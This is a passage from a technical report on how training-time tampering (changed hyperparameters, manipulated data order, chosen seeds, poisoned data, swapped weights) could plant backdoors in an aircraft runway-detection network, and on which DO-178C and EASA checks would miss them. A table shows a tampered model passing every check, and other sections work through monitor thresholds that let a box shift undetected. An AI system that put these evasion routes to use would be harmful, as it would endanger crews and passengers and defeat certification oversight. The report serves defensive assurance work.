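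An insider might therefore make the detector easier to fool by raising the learning rate, though not so far that training fails. The weakness only matters if somebody later attacks the camera's input, and the insider would need to know what kind of attack to expect. Zimmer and Karame found the opposite pattern against attackers who refine their images by querying the model itself, with smoother models being harder to fool. They were looking for good defensive settings and did not study tampering.

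Augmentation can harm particular classes even when it helps on average. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared models trained on ImageNet with and without random cropping, five of each. Cropping lowered the accuracy of about 12% of the classes. "Cassette player" lost 22 percentage points and "maillot" lost 21, in all 25 comparisons between a model trained with cropping and one trained without. The researchers could see no pattern in which classes suffered. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) reports that stronger cropping can raise average accuracy up to a point, after which severe losses in some classes lower it. Different classes also do best at different strengths, so any single strength is a compromise, and an attacker could choose the one that most harms a particular class.

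None of these studies involved an attacker or a runway. Because the losses show no visible pattern, an attacker would probably have to train many models to find an augmentation setting that lowers accuracy on night approaches and little else. A developer who reports accuracy separately for night approaches would notice the drop.

Class weights are a more direct way to do this. The training loop that Debian archives multiplies each step by the weight of the example's class, so setting that weight to 0.01 is much like cutting the learning rate to a hundredth for that class alone. If a developer had given snow-covered runways their own class, such a low weight would leave the snow images in the data set but remove most of their influence. The detector's loss of accuracy on snow would depend on what it can learn about runways from the other images. This is inferred from the arithmetic, and no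 experiment here confirms it.

An attacker can sometimes change a hyperparameter without opening the configuration file, by poisoning the training data. Many developers let a program search for the best regularisation strength, as scikit-learn recommends. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) examines how such a search behaves on poisoned data. The search can select more regularisation as the attack gets stronger, because regularisation partly cancels the damage. The shift helps the defender in this case, but it also means that a setting can come unaltered from the approved procedure and still reflect an attack on the data.

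An attacker's choice of hyperparameters can also make a poisoning attack more effective, though the attacker still has to supply the backdoor. In federated learning, which researchers have proposed for satellite constellations, several participants train copies of a model on their own data and combine the results. A malicious participant controls its own hyperparameters. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) works out which hyperparameters make a backdoor most effective, given the settings that the honest participants use.

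### The order of the data and the random seed

The attacks that researchers have demonstrated most fully date from 2021 to 2023 and exploit the randomness in training. The order of the training examples affects the resulting model, but training programs normally shuffle them on the assumption that one random order is as good as another. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 with η = 0.5, and one example pulls it towards 1 while another pulls it towards 0, each with λ = 1. If the example that pulls towards 1 comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. The later example has more influence on the final weight.

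Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, turned this into an attack. Their attacker sits between the stored data and the training program, for example in the operating system or the software that picks the examples. The attacker trains a small stand-in model on the same data to learn which images are hard to classify. Sorting the images into new batches by difficulty cut test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 90% to 31% or less. Changing only the order of the batches cut accuracy to between 78% and 80%. On a set of news articles, changing the batch order made almost no difference.

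Losses of this size would be obvious in a test. The paper's backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker first calculates how a batch of images with the trigger would change the weights, then searches the clean data for a batch that would change them in nearly the same way, and feeds that batch to the program. The model learns to respond to the trigger even though none of its training images contain it. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so about 10% of the images would be assigned to the attacker's class by chance.

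| Training | Accuracy on clean test images | Images with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.6% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary poisoning, trigger added to the images | 73.3% | 99.7% |
| Clean images only, flag-like trigger, attacker can see the model | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Clean images only, flag-like trigger, attacker cannot see the model | 80.2% | 56.3% |
| Clean images only, white-line trigger, attacker can see the model | 78.0% | 33.9% |
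| Clean images only, white-line trigger, attacker cannot see the model | 80.8% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on clean images stays close to normal, and inspecting the whole data set would reveal no altered images or labels. But the attack's success with the flag-like trigger varied widely between target classes, and both triggers affected about 30% of the picture, which would be hard to arrange near a runway. The backdoor version also repeats some images and omits others, so a log of the images the program used could expose it.

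Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, tampered with a different random choice. Dropout, a common technique, switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step, and the dropout rate sets how many. The attacker keeps to the approved rate but chooses which parts to switch off. On CIFAR-100, this reduced precision for the apple class from 81.7% to 47.1%, so more than half of the images the model labelled as apples were something else. Overall accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 60.9% for normal training. A runway detector with the equivalent fault would report runways where there are none.

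The figures for the attack are the best of five attempts, while those for normal training are an average of five runs. The attack barely worked on MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits. A cruder version made the CIFAR-100 model misclassify every apple but lowered overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. Yuan and colleagues note that developers may overlook such attacks if they check only overall accuracy and not the results for each class.

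Both attacks need malicious code in the training environment, which goes further than editing a setting. An attacker who could change only the random seed could not directly control the order of the data, but could train the model with many seeds and keep the version that best served the attack. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, give an idea of how much choice the attacker would have. They trained a small network 50 times on US income data. The overall score hardly varied, but the difference in accuracy between men and women varied a great deal, mostly because of the order of the data. The random starting weights had little influence. Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the group with the fewest examples.

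The researchers also trained finished models for one more epoch on the same data, deliberately ordered so that the last batches contained three low-income women for every high-income one. This widened the gap between the groups while overall accuracy held steady. The most recent batches affected the gap so strongly that it varied as much between epochs of a single run as between separate runs. An attacker might therefore get a similar choice of models from one run just by deciding when to stop training. The network was tiny and its task was unrelated to flight, but a runway data set also has conditions with few examples.

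A bad seed is difficult to challenge afterwards. Repeating the training with the recorded seed produces the same poor model, which seems to confirm that nothing went wrong. Training with several new seeds and comparing the results for each condition would be more likely to expose the bad seed, but it requires more training runs. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness used to select their data came from, much as cryptographers have to for their keys. For a seed, this could mean drawing it from a source that nobody on the project controls.

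## What DO-178C verification establishes about a learned component

An attacker may change the training images, the learning rate or the order of the data, but the harm always ends up in the weights. On an aircraft the weights are part of the software, so the engineers who verify that software have a late chance to notice the harm. Most of them work to DO-178C, which a joint US and European committee finished in 2011, before machine learning was a realistic option for aircraft.

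### The chain from requirement to code

DO-178C lists objectives but rarely explains how they add up to safe software. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, worked out the missing argument at NASA for the FAA. For level D they reduce it to two claims: the high-level requirements correctly refine what the system needs from its software, and the program on board satisfies those requirements. More critical software needs further steps in between. For the runway detector, the steps might be:

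- System requirement: the display shows the crew where the runway is.
- High-level requirement: the software draws a box around the runway in at least 95% of pictures taken within 6,000 metres.
- Low-level requirement: the software scales each picture to 128 by 128 pixels before processing it.
- Source code, which a programmer can write from the low-level requirement without further information.
- Tests, which engineers derive from the requirements and not from the code.

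The developer records links from every requirement to its code and tests, and from every piece of code back to a requirement. Once the tests pass, engineers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. Code that no test has run may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that was not requested.

| Level | Number of objectives | Objectives for low-level requirements | Structural coverage |
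|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Yes | Every statement and decision, and every condition within a decision shown to affect its outcome |
| B | 69 | Yes | Every statement and decision |
| C | 62 | Yes | Every statement |
| D | 26 | No | None |
| E | 0 | No | None |

From level C upwards, these checks also give some protection against sabotage, although the committee did not write them for that. Suppose a dishonest programmer adds a line that moves the box whenever a certain pattern is in view. A reviewer could find the line because it has no requirement behind it, or because tests derived from the requirements will probably never run it.

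Holloway and Graydon often found no stated reason why certain objectives were enough to support a conclusion. This makes machine learning harder to accommodate, because a developer who cannot meet an objective has no official explanation of what it was meant to prevent.

### Where the chain breaks

A programmer who writes a conventional navigation filter can justify its numbers from physics or from a requirement. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains why nobody can do this for a learned runway detector. The detector may have millions of weights, different groups of them become active for different images, and the training program sets them all from examples. An engineer would therefore have to trace the training data, rather than each weight, to a requirement.

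Structural coverage breaks down in a different way, because engineers can achieve it but learn almost nothing from it. One layer of a network calculates

h = max(0, W·x + b)

where x is the layer's input and W and b are weights. A programmer implements this with a few loops and a comparison with zero, and the same lines serve for any values of W and b. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage.

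A toy backdoor shows what such a figure can hide. Let t be a number between 0 and 1, calculated in an earlier layer, that measures how strongly the trigger appears in the picture. One unit of the network then calculates

h = max(0, t − 0.9)

and the last layer moves the box sideways by 100·h pixels. In ordinary pictures t stays below 0.9, so h is zero and the box stays in place. With the trigger fully in view, t is 1, h is 0.1 and the box moves by 10 pixels. This is the dishonest programmer's extra line in another form, but now it consists of numbers. Every test picture runs the code that calculates h, because all units share it, and the comparison with zero will come out both ways somewhere in the network.

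Researchers have proposed measuring which units the tests activate instead of which lines they run. This would expose the toy backdoor, whose unit never becomes active in testing, but a trained backdoor may not have its own unit. Nobody has yet established how much of this coverage each assurance level should require. Vidot and colleagues conclude more generally that learning can introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent.

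### Fitting a trained model into the standard

DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for data that changes a program's behaviour without changing the program. Configuration tables are one example, and a network's weights seem to fit the definition too. The developer must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is feasible for a small table. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network, so they reject treating weights as parameter data. A developer who could meet the requirement would also have ruled out backdoors, since the response to a trigger is part of that behaviour.

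Their alternative comes from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, in which engineers build a model of the desired behaviour and produce code from it. They place training at system level, before the software life cycle begins. The trained model then enters that life cycle as low-level requirements. A programmer can write the code directly from them because the model consists of simple arithmetic. The high-level requirements are ordinary text.

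At level D, treating the trained model as the design formally solves the traceability problem, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there. This approach is legitimate, but *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that existing standards may not achieve the purpose of certification even where they can be applied. Engineers then check the code against the trained model, so if somebody has tampered with the weights, the code must match the altered weights, and restoring the original ones in the code would count as an error.

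DO-178C verification can also cover training data. In a case study in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel treated the data as part of the high-level requirements, so colleagues had to review it for accuracy and consistency. Their synthetic data set had 500 images, few enough for a person to look at each one. At ten seconds per image, a reviewer would need about 300 hours for the 110,000 images of the LARD runway data set, and could still miss a clean-label attack, in which every label is correct.

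Durand and colleagues, from the autonomous-flight company Xwing and Stanford University, propose judging a model by its performance, much as engineers qualify hardware, without explaining its weights. They argue that network designs change too quickly to certify each one, and that the performance of the whole system matters more than its inner workings. The developer would estimate how often the model will fail across the conditions in which it will fly. In their example, a detector may miss the runway in no more than 1 in 10,000 approaches.

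Weighting each condition by how often it occurs naturally is a reasonable way to estimate the rate of accidental failures, but it makes the estimate misleading for a backdoor. A trigger that never occurs naturally adds nothing to the estimated failure rate, yet an attacker can make it appear on a chosen approach.

### Comparing the trained model with the inference model

Engineers convert the trained model into an inference model before it flies, and they need evidence that the inference model does the same job. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Airbus Helicopters and the French research agency ONERA developed. Engineers first export the trained model to a precise description of its calculations, without training details such as the learning rate. The inference model has to implement this description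 and meet the accuracy limits that the trained model met.

For the largest error, the reasoning takes one line. Let f be the correct answer, f₁ the trained model's answer and f₂ the inference model's. Then

max |f₂ − f| ≤ max |f₁ − f| + max |f₂ − f₁|

If R is the largest error the designer will accept, the conversion may add at most R − max |f₁ − f|. For a model that estimates a helicopter's weight, R was 1.0 and the trained model's largest error was 0.55, which left about 0.44 for the conversion. Valot and colleagues calculated similar margins for seven other measures of accuracy, the strictest of which left 0.008.

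They then compared the two models on 4,288 samples. A version with 32-bit numbers on an embedded processor differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007 and passed. A 16-bit integer version differed by 0.0004 and also passed, but a 12-bit integer version differed by 0.02 and failed. Another model, which estimates the loads on a helicopter, also stayed within its margin at 32 bits.

The method is useful for detecting accidental damage during conversion, and it doesn't require the correct answers. But it compares the inference model only with the trained model, so if the trained model contains a backdoor, a good conversion will preserve it.

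The comparison gives incomplete protection even against somebody who tampers with the conversion itself, because it used test samples, and a change that stays dormant on all of them produces no difference. Valot and colleagues suggest that future work might prove a bound on the difference instead of sampling, which would help if the proof covered every possible input. Somebody could tamper with the conversion at several points. Valot and colleagues always had to adjust the exported file by hand or by script before the code generators would accept it, and they rebuilt the weight estimator by hand in another design tool. They add that it is unclear whether the two models are equivalent unless there is a qualified conversion tool, enough experience of the tool in service, or a review of both versions.

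### When a tool needs qualification

DO-330, the companion standard on software tools, addresses how dependable those tools must be. AdaCore, which makes programming tools, explains that the committee wanted to encourage automation as long as a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. According to Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, developers have to qualify a tool when they use it to achieve a DO-178C objective without verifying its output. The rigor of qualification depends on the assurance level and on whether the tool could insert an error into the flight software or only fail to detect one.

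Training software can insert an error into flight software because it writes the weights that go on board. It must therefore be qualified as a development tool unless somebody verifies its output. On the FAA's scale of tool qualification levels, from 1 (most demanding) to 5, such a tool needs level 3 for software at assurance level C and level 4 for software at level D.

Developers have a good argument that the training program's output is checked. They test the trained model on separate data and verify the inference model again, so a fault in the training program that harms the detector should show up as a poor score. This fits the general logic of qualification, since TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* lists the chance of finding an error elsewhere in the life cycle as one reason a tool's risk may be acceptable. Training libraries also change often, which would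 make repeated qualification expensive.

The argument for not qualifying the tool depends on what verification can detect. Testing a detector on ordinary pictures verifies only how it behaves on such pictures. A malicious add-on, such as the one that Rahaman and colleagues built for ONNX Runtime, changes the detector's response to a mark that the test set does not contain. Nobody has verified that response, so the argument no longer holds.

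Tool qualification would not prevent data poisoning either, because DO-330 concerns errors in tools, and a training program that produces a backdoored model from poisoned images is working correctly. The main benefit would be control over the installation. The FAA expects developers to analyse the effects of any change to a qualified tool or the environment in which it runs. An attacker who installed an add-on would not report it, but an administrator could find it by comparing the installed software with the approved version.

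### When configuration management begins

DO-178C has six configuration management objectives, which all apply at levels A to D. The developer has to identify every item, set baselines (approved versions from which later work proceeds), control changes, archive the records, control loading and control the tools used in development. Dmitriev and colleagues consider these objectives independent of technology, so developers can apply them to images and weights as well as to code. The developer also has to protect the archive against unauthorised changes, and few other parts of DO-178C deal with unauthorised actions.

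Configuration management protects an item once the developer places it under control. If training happens at system level, DO-178C applies to the model once it enters the software life cycle. Before that point, ARP4754A, the general standard for aircraft systems, requires configuration management only in general terms. A developer who treats the training data as requirements also brings the data under control, but that step doesn't by itself cover the hyperparameters, the random seed or borrowed starting weights.

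DO-178C covers training-time attacks at most implicitly, and only for files already under configuration control. It does not require anyone to show that a file was genuine when it entered the archive. If an attacker alters the weights before that, configuration management protects the altered version.

The controls on loading come later still and protect the software as it moves from the archive to the aircraft. Besides protection against corrupted or partial files, the FAA asks for mechanisms that stop anyone from accidentally enabling the loading function in flight.

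### Trials with real components

Dmitriev and colleagues tested their approach on a component that finds airport signs while an aircraft taxis. Their level D version only informs the pilot. They trained a small image network, YOLOv2, mostly on flight simulator images, plus about 50 real frames from online videos. They set four hyperparameters by systematic search, including a learning rate of 0.001, and left the rest at their defaults. The network had to find 95% of the signs and found more than 99%.

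In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) then raised the component to level C, where it can warn the crew or brake the aircraft. They added a second network with a different structure, which a different person had trained using another programming language and images from another simulator. A monitor compares the two networks' results and withholds the output if they disagree.

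*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a third trial, which assessed a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. The assessment combined automatic checks and human reviews into a score out of 100.

| Component | Level | What the researchers achieved | What they left out or justified in another way |
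|---|---|---|---|
| Sign detector, one network | D | 8 of 11 development and verification objectives, two of them because the same text served as system and software requirements | Software architecture; producing and loading the code; compatibility with the aircraft's computer |
| Sign detector, two networks | C | 14 of the 23 objectives analysed for level C, and 4 more by testing the model instead of the code | 5 objectives, including traceability of low-level requirements and statement coverage |
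| Vehicle detector | D | An overall score of 74.7, which they call moderate assurance | Tests with deliberately deceptive inputs; a procedure for updates after certification |

The level D trial supports the claim that DO-178C's activities find unintentional mistakes. When the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images, the team investigated and found badly placed bounding boxes in the training data and too few examples of some conditions. They left out three objectives because they saw no difference between learned and ordinary software for those objectives. The eight objectives they met did not require anyone to question the learning rate.

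At level C, the team dropped the objectives that best expose unintended functions. They justified this mainly by the second network, which protects against tampering as well as error. An attacker who poisons one data set changes only one network, and if the two networks then disagree strongly, the crew loses the output instead of receiving a false one.

How much an attacker could still do depends on the monitor's threshold. The monitor divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and accepts any result of at least 0.32. For two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, this ratio is

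(1 − s) / (1 + s)

which reaches 0.32 when s is about 0.52. The monitor passes on the first network's box, so an attacker who controls that network could move the box by half its width without triggering the monitor. The team chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and a stricter one would have withheld more correct results. For a runway detector, the two data sets would also have to use independent runway coordinates, or a single false entry could mislead both networks in the same way.

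The scoring in the third trial gives little weight to the controls that matter most against tampering. Configuration management scored 61.5 and counted for 15% of the total, while verification scored 90 and counted for 35%. With no points for configuration management, the detector would still have scored about 65.5, above the limit of 60 below which assurance counts as insufficient. A developer who followed this method could therefore earn a passable score with no dependable record of who changed the model. Sridhar and colleagues chose the weights themselves and present the evaluation as preliminary.

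### Tampered weights, check by check

Suppose a runway detector with a single network is going through the level C checks, and an attacker has write access to the server that holds the trained model. Shortly before the freeze, the attacker copies the model and trains it further in private until its predicted box moves sideways whenever a striped sheet lies beside the runway. The attacker then replaces the original file with the altered model. The requirements, images, labels, hyperparameters and program code do not change.

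| Check | What the engineers compare | Why the tampered detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| Review of requirements and data | The requirements with the system's needs, and the images with the requirements | The attacker changed neither |
| Performance test | The detector's boxes with the labels of the test set | No test picture shows the striped sheet |
| Robustness test | The boxes with the labels in fog, poor light and similar conditions | These pictures do not show it either |
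| Freeze and baseline | The file with its entry in the archive | The developer made the entry from the tampered file |
| Code review | The code with the trained model | The code implements the tampered weights correctly |
| Structural coverage | The lines that ran with all the lines | Every picture runs the same arithmetic |
| Conversion | The inference model's output with the trained model's | Both contain the backdoor |
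| Test on the aircraft's computer | Speed, memory use and output with the requirements | The network has the same size and structure as before |
| Loading | The part number and integrity check with the approved release | The approved release is the tampered one |

The engineers can do all of these jobs properly. After the robustness test, they compare each version of the detector only with an earlier version that already contains the backdoor. They review genuine requirements and data, but the weights no longer come from that material.

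This is a thought experiment, and none of the three trials used a tampered model. A careless attacker could lower the detector's accuracy and so fail the performance test, or a test picture might contain something similar to the trigger. A second, independently trained network would limit how far the box could move.

The most direct way to catch the swap is to compare the frozen file with a fingerprint taken automatically when the approved training run ended. Durand and colleagues list the records a developer would need to repeat the training, including the data, hyperparameters, starting weights, random seeds and logs. But they consider the model and the test data sufficient for certification, and an assessor with only those could not tell if someone had replaced the file.

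## Assurance of the training process in EASA guidance and ED-324/ARP6983

DO-178C's controls take effect when a trained model enters the software life cycle, and by then an attacker may already have changed it. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, gives guidance for the work before that point. It sets objectives for the data, the training run and the trained model, and suggests ways to meet many of them. EASA calls the objectives a first usable set, not definitive guidance. They are not law, but the agency can apply them to a certification project through special conditions. An industry committee is also writing a standard for the same work, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

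### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm runs down from the system's requirements to the design of its smallest parts, and the right arm runs up through tests of the parts, the subsystems and the whole. EASA adds another V for machine learning, making a W. The developer first prepares the data, plans the training, trains the model and verifies it, then converts the trained model into an inference model and verifies the inference model on the aircraft's computer. Parts without machine learning follow the ordinary V at the same time.

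Teams usually tune a model over several rounds, and they may also return to the data after a poor result on the test set. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set, since the old one has influenced the design. This iteration is normal engineering, but it can hide an attack, because a malicious change to the learning rate between two runs looks like another attempt to improve the model.

How much an objective helps depends on whether the problem is a careless error, a crude attack or a careful attack. A careless error might be a mistyped learning rate or a misplaced label. A crude attack does damage that shows in the overall results, or leaves files that no longer match the records. In a careful attack, someone who knows the procedure plants a fault that ordinary images do not trigger, such as a backdoor. The judgements below are based on the wording of the objectives and how the attacks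 work, not on trials in which someone attempted an attack.

| Objective | What the developer does | Careless error | Crude attack | Careful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-02, DM-07 | Checks images and labels against the data requirements | Likely to catch | Likely to catch | Catches edited labels if someone regenerates them from a clean source |
| LM-02 | Writes down the hyperparameters and the training environment | Catches if someone compares plan and run | Same | Misses a harmful value that entered the plan |
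| LM-03 | Qualifies the training environment where relying on it | May catch | May catch | Unlikely to catch |
| LM-05, LM-09 | Records the training curves and the test results | Likely to catch | Likely to catch | Misses |
| LM-11 | Analyses how far results move when training conditions vary | Likely to catch | Likely to catch | May catch a hand-picked seed, but misses a backdoor in the data |
| IMP-06, IMP-08 | Compares the inference model with the trained model | Likely to catch | Likely to catch | Misses |
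| CM-01 | Keeps versions and controls changes | May catch | Likely to catch | Catches only changes after the approved version |
| QA-01 | Checks that the team followed its plans | May catch | May catch | Unlikely to catch |
| RU-01 to RU-03 | Assesses a borrowed model | May catch | May catch | Misses |

### Data management

The developer first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component has to work. For the runway detector, these would include distance, approach angle, weather, time of day and image blur from vibration. The developer then derives the data requirements from this domain. Objective DA-04 requires the developer to specify the data's accuracy, origin and labelling, and the mechanisms that protect it from corruption in storage, processing or transmission.

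A note under the objective assigns deliberate corruption to a different chapter, on organisations, although that last item sounds like protection against tampering. In that chapter, EASA expects a company to assess its information security risks continuously and suggests that it consider unauthorised changes to the training, validation and test sets. The concept paper therefore covers data poisoning by name. The suggested scenarios do not mention hyperparameters, training code or starting weights, so the paper covers attacks on those at most implicitly, through its general objectives on security risk (IS-01 to IS-03).

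Objective DM-07 covers checking the data. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into cells and counting the images in each. An empty cell would show that a condition, such as steep approaches at dusk, was missing from the data set. Dividing four quantities into ten steps each gives 10,000 cells, so 55,000 images, half of the LARD set, would average 5.5 per cell. If an attacker added 250 poisoned images spread over the cells, the average would rise from 5.5 to 5.525. The figure of 250 comes from the language-model experiments and is only illustrative.

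The developer also checks whether the images are representative, meaning that conditions appear in the right proportions. One method on EASA's list, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, takes a single quantity such as altitude. It compares the share of images at or below each altitude with the share there should be, and measures the largest gap. Even if all 250 poisoned images showed the same altitude, they could widen that gap by no more than

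250 / 55,250 ≈ 0.0045

At the usual 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about

1.36 / √55,250 ≈ 0.0058

The amount of poisoned data is too small to trigger the alarm by itself. An attacker who alters existing images instead of adding new ones does not change the distribution of altitudes at all.

EASA's advice on traceability is more useful against tampering. EASA recommends an unambiguous trail from every data set back to its source, with every operation along the way reproducible. Rerunning the labelling script on the original scenario files and runway coordinates reproduces the original labels, and comparing these with the stored labels exposes any later edit, however small. This could defeat even a careful attacker, but only if the scenario files and coordinates are themselves clean and a reviewer actually reruns the script, rather than just checking that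 it could be rerun.

For data from outside the company, EASA also allows the developer to start the trail at a later stage and explain how others managed the data up to that point. For example, a developer who downloads satellite images might start the trail at the download, which leaves out any earlier changes to the images.

Labelling often involves outsiders too. If a developer hires another company to draw the boxes, EASA expects the developer to set the quality requirements the supplier must meet. A requirement that 99% of the boxes be accurate would allow a dishonest employee to misplace 550 boxes out of 55,000. The LARD team instead used a learned model to correct its coordinates. EASA discusses such AI tools in its September 2026 conference paper. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related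 work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets, and ideally should consist of real data. Testing on photographs from actual flights could reveal shifted runway coordinates, but only if the photographs' labels came from an independent survey.

### Planning and running the training

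Under objective LM-02, the developer writes requirements for training before it starts. EASA's list includes the learning algorithm, the cost function, the weight initialisation method, the hardware and software of the training environment, and "hyper-parameters and parameters identification and setting". LM-02 is the objective that most directly addresses a changed learning rate. If the plan gives a rate of 0.001 and the log of the final run shows 0.6, a reviewer knows that something is wrong without having to decide whether the change was accidental or deliberate.

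Somebody has to make that comparison, however. Under LM-10 the developer tests the trained model's behaviour against the requirements, but this cannot confirm the learning rate, because the finished weights contain no record of it. A careful insider would avoid a mismatch by proposing a harmful value during normal tuning. For example, the team could unknowingly adopt a class weight that almost removes the influence of snow-covered runways and write it into the plan, and every later comparison would then find a match.

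Under LM-02, the developer also confirms that the system cannot keep learning in service. EASA will not accept online learning for now, so aircraft avoid the on-board retraining that Thummala and colleagues expect on future spacecraft.

The software that runs the training falls under LM-03, which reads: "document the credit sought from the training environment and qualify the environment accordingly". A developer claims credit when they rely on the environment to work correctly instead of checking its output. As under DO-330, a developer can avoid most of the qualification by testing the finished model thoroughly, but those tests miss a trigger the developer does not know about. EASA suggests no method for meeting LM-03, so it is unclear whether qualification would include looking for a malicious add-on like the one that Rahaman and colleagues built.

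LM-05 requires the developer to record how the loss and the error change during training. These records are a good defence against crude tampering with the learning rate, because a rate that is too high makes the loss fluctuate or rise, and an engineer can see this in the curve before testing the model. They do not expose a backdoor, which leaves the validation curve looking normal.

Objective LM-07 calls for evidence that the training is reproducible. EASA treats this mainly as a statistical matter of whether a family of models gives similar results when trained on different samples of the data, which the developer can check by training on different subsets. As a stricter check, the developer could repeat the exact run from the archived data, settings and seed and compare the resulting weights with the frozen file. If the computers reproduce the calculation exactly, this comparison would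 reveal whether an attacker had swapped the file before the freeze. LM-07 allows such a check but does not clearly require it.

### Verifying the trained model

The most mathematical objectives, LM-04 and LM-14, concern generalisation, which is how well results from development carry over to operation. The gap between the two is

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out the expected error in service. The developer has to give a bound ε that G stays below with a probability of at least 1 − δ. One of the classical bounds that EASA reproduces is

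G < √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

N is the number of training examples, and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern the family of models can fit. With N = 55,000, δ = 0.01 and d = 10,000 (probably an underestimate for a network with millions of weights), the bound is 0.66. An error rate always lies between 0 and 1, so a guarantee to within 66 percentage points is useless.

EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the amount of data is unreasonable, and it allows a bound from a large test set instead. A standard formula, √(ln(1/δ) / 2N), gives a bound of about 0.0065 for N = 55,000 test images. This bound is useful, but it assumes that the images are independent, and many pictures of the same runway are not independent.

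Even a perfect bound would not rule out a backdoor, because E_out, like the failure rate that Durand and colleagues propose, does not count failures caused by a trigger that never occurs by chance. The theory also assumes that the training examples are representative of the conditions in service. An attacker who poisons the data breaks that assumption, and the calculation does not detect it.

LM-11 is the objective that comes closest to testing the training process rather than the trained model. It calls for the developer to "provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms". EASA lists possible causes of instability, including replaced data points, labelling errors, random starting weights and hyperparameter tuning. A developer would normally investigate these by training the model several times under slightly different conditions.

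This would reveal a learning rate close to the point of failure. In the one-weight example with λ = 4, a rate of 0.3 multiplies the error by −0.2 at each step, so the model trains well. Doubling the rate to 0.6 multiplies the error by −1.4 at each step, so training diverges.

Stability analysis could also expose a seed that an attacker chose for its bad effects. Suppose an attacker trains 50 models with different seeds and keeps the one that does worst on night approaches. If the developer then trains ten more with fresh seeds, the attacker's model will do worse at night than all ten with a probability of 50/60, or about 83%. The developer has to report night results separately to see this. Ranking last among eleven models would not prove tampering, but it would justify a closer look.

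A backdoor in the data also survives repeated training. If each new run leaves out a random tenth of the images, about 225 of the 250 poisoned ones remain, and the backdoor will probably return every time. The resulting models behave alike, so the training appears stable. Leaving out one image source at a time would remove the poisoned images if they all came from a single supplier. But the models would then differ only on images with the trigger, which the developer does not have.

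Other objectives concern the finished model's response to unusual inputs. Under LM-13, the developer tests the model in fog, snow and conditions outside the design domain, and on "adversarial" cases, which no requirement mentions but which may disrupt the model. EASA suggests using optimisation tools that simulate an attacker's search for such inputs, and this search might find a trigger by chance. Formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, are so far limited to local evaluations, which cover only small changes to a single image. A striped sheet beside the runway would be too large a change for such a proof to cover.

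Under LM-16, the developer then confirms that the tests were thorough. EASA suggests measuring this by coverage of all pairs of parameter values in the design domain. Ten parameters with five values each give 1,125 pairs, a manageable number to test, but nearly ten million full combinations. An attacker could exploit this gap by planting a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as night, rain and an approach from the left.

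### Conversion, records and audits

The implementation objectives apply once the trained model is final. The developer identifies every conversion step and the tools it needs (IMP-04), confirms that the conversion preserved the model's properties (IMP-06) and runs the test set again on the inference model (IMP-08). Later tests use the aircraft's computer and the real sensors. EASA expects developers to need specialised techniques such as formal methods for IMP-06. These steps are good at finding rounding errors and damaged files, and they would expose crude tampering with the conversion. But like the comparison by Valot and colleagues, they miss a change that doesn't affect the model's output on the test images.

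Configuration management starts earlier than under DO-178C. CM-01 applies configuration management, including versioning, approved baselines, change control, reproducibility and archiving, to all the life-cycle data of the ML constituent. The suggested method covers the collected data, the three data sets used to produce the frozen model and "all the tooling used during the transformation of the data". These controls prevent an attacker from replacing a batch of labels unnoticed after the team has approved it.

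The method does not name the training program, hyperparameters, seed or starting weights. The objective covers them by implication, because a developer can hardly reproduce a training run without them, but one who worked only from the suggested list could leave them out. As with DO-178C, the archive preserves any poisoned image that was in the first approved version.

EASA also recommends automated pipelines for preparing data and for building and testing models. With automation, fewer people have a reason to change files by hand, so an unexplained manual change is easier to notice. Automation also makes the pipeline's scripts a more valuable target, because one altered line affects every later run.

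Under QA-01, quality assurance must have the required independence, meaning that people outside the development team check whether the team followed its plans. An auditor could discover that somebody had skipped a review or trained the final model on an unregistered computer. The auditor would find no departure from the plans if an attacker worked through the approved process with valid permissions and complete paperwork.

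### Borrowed models

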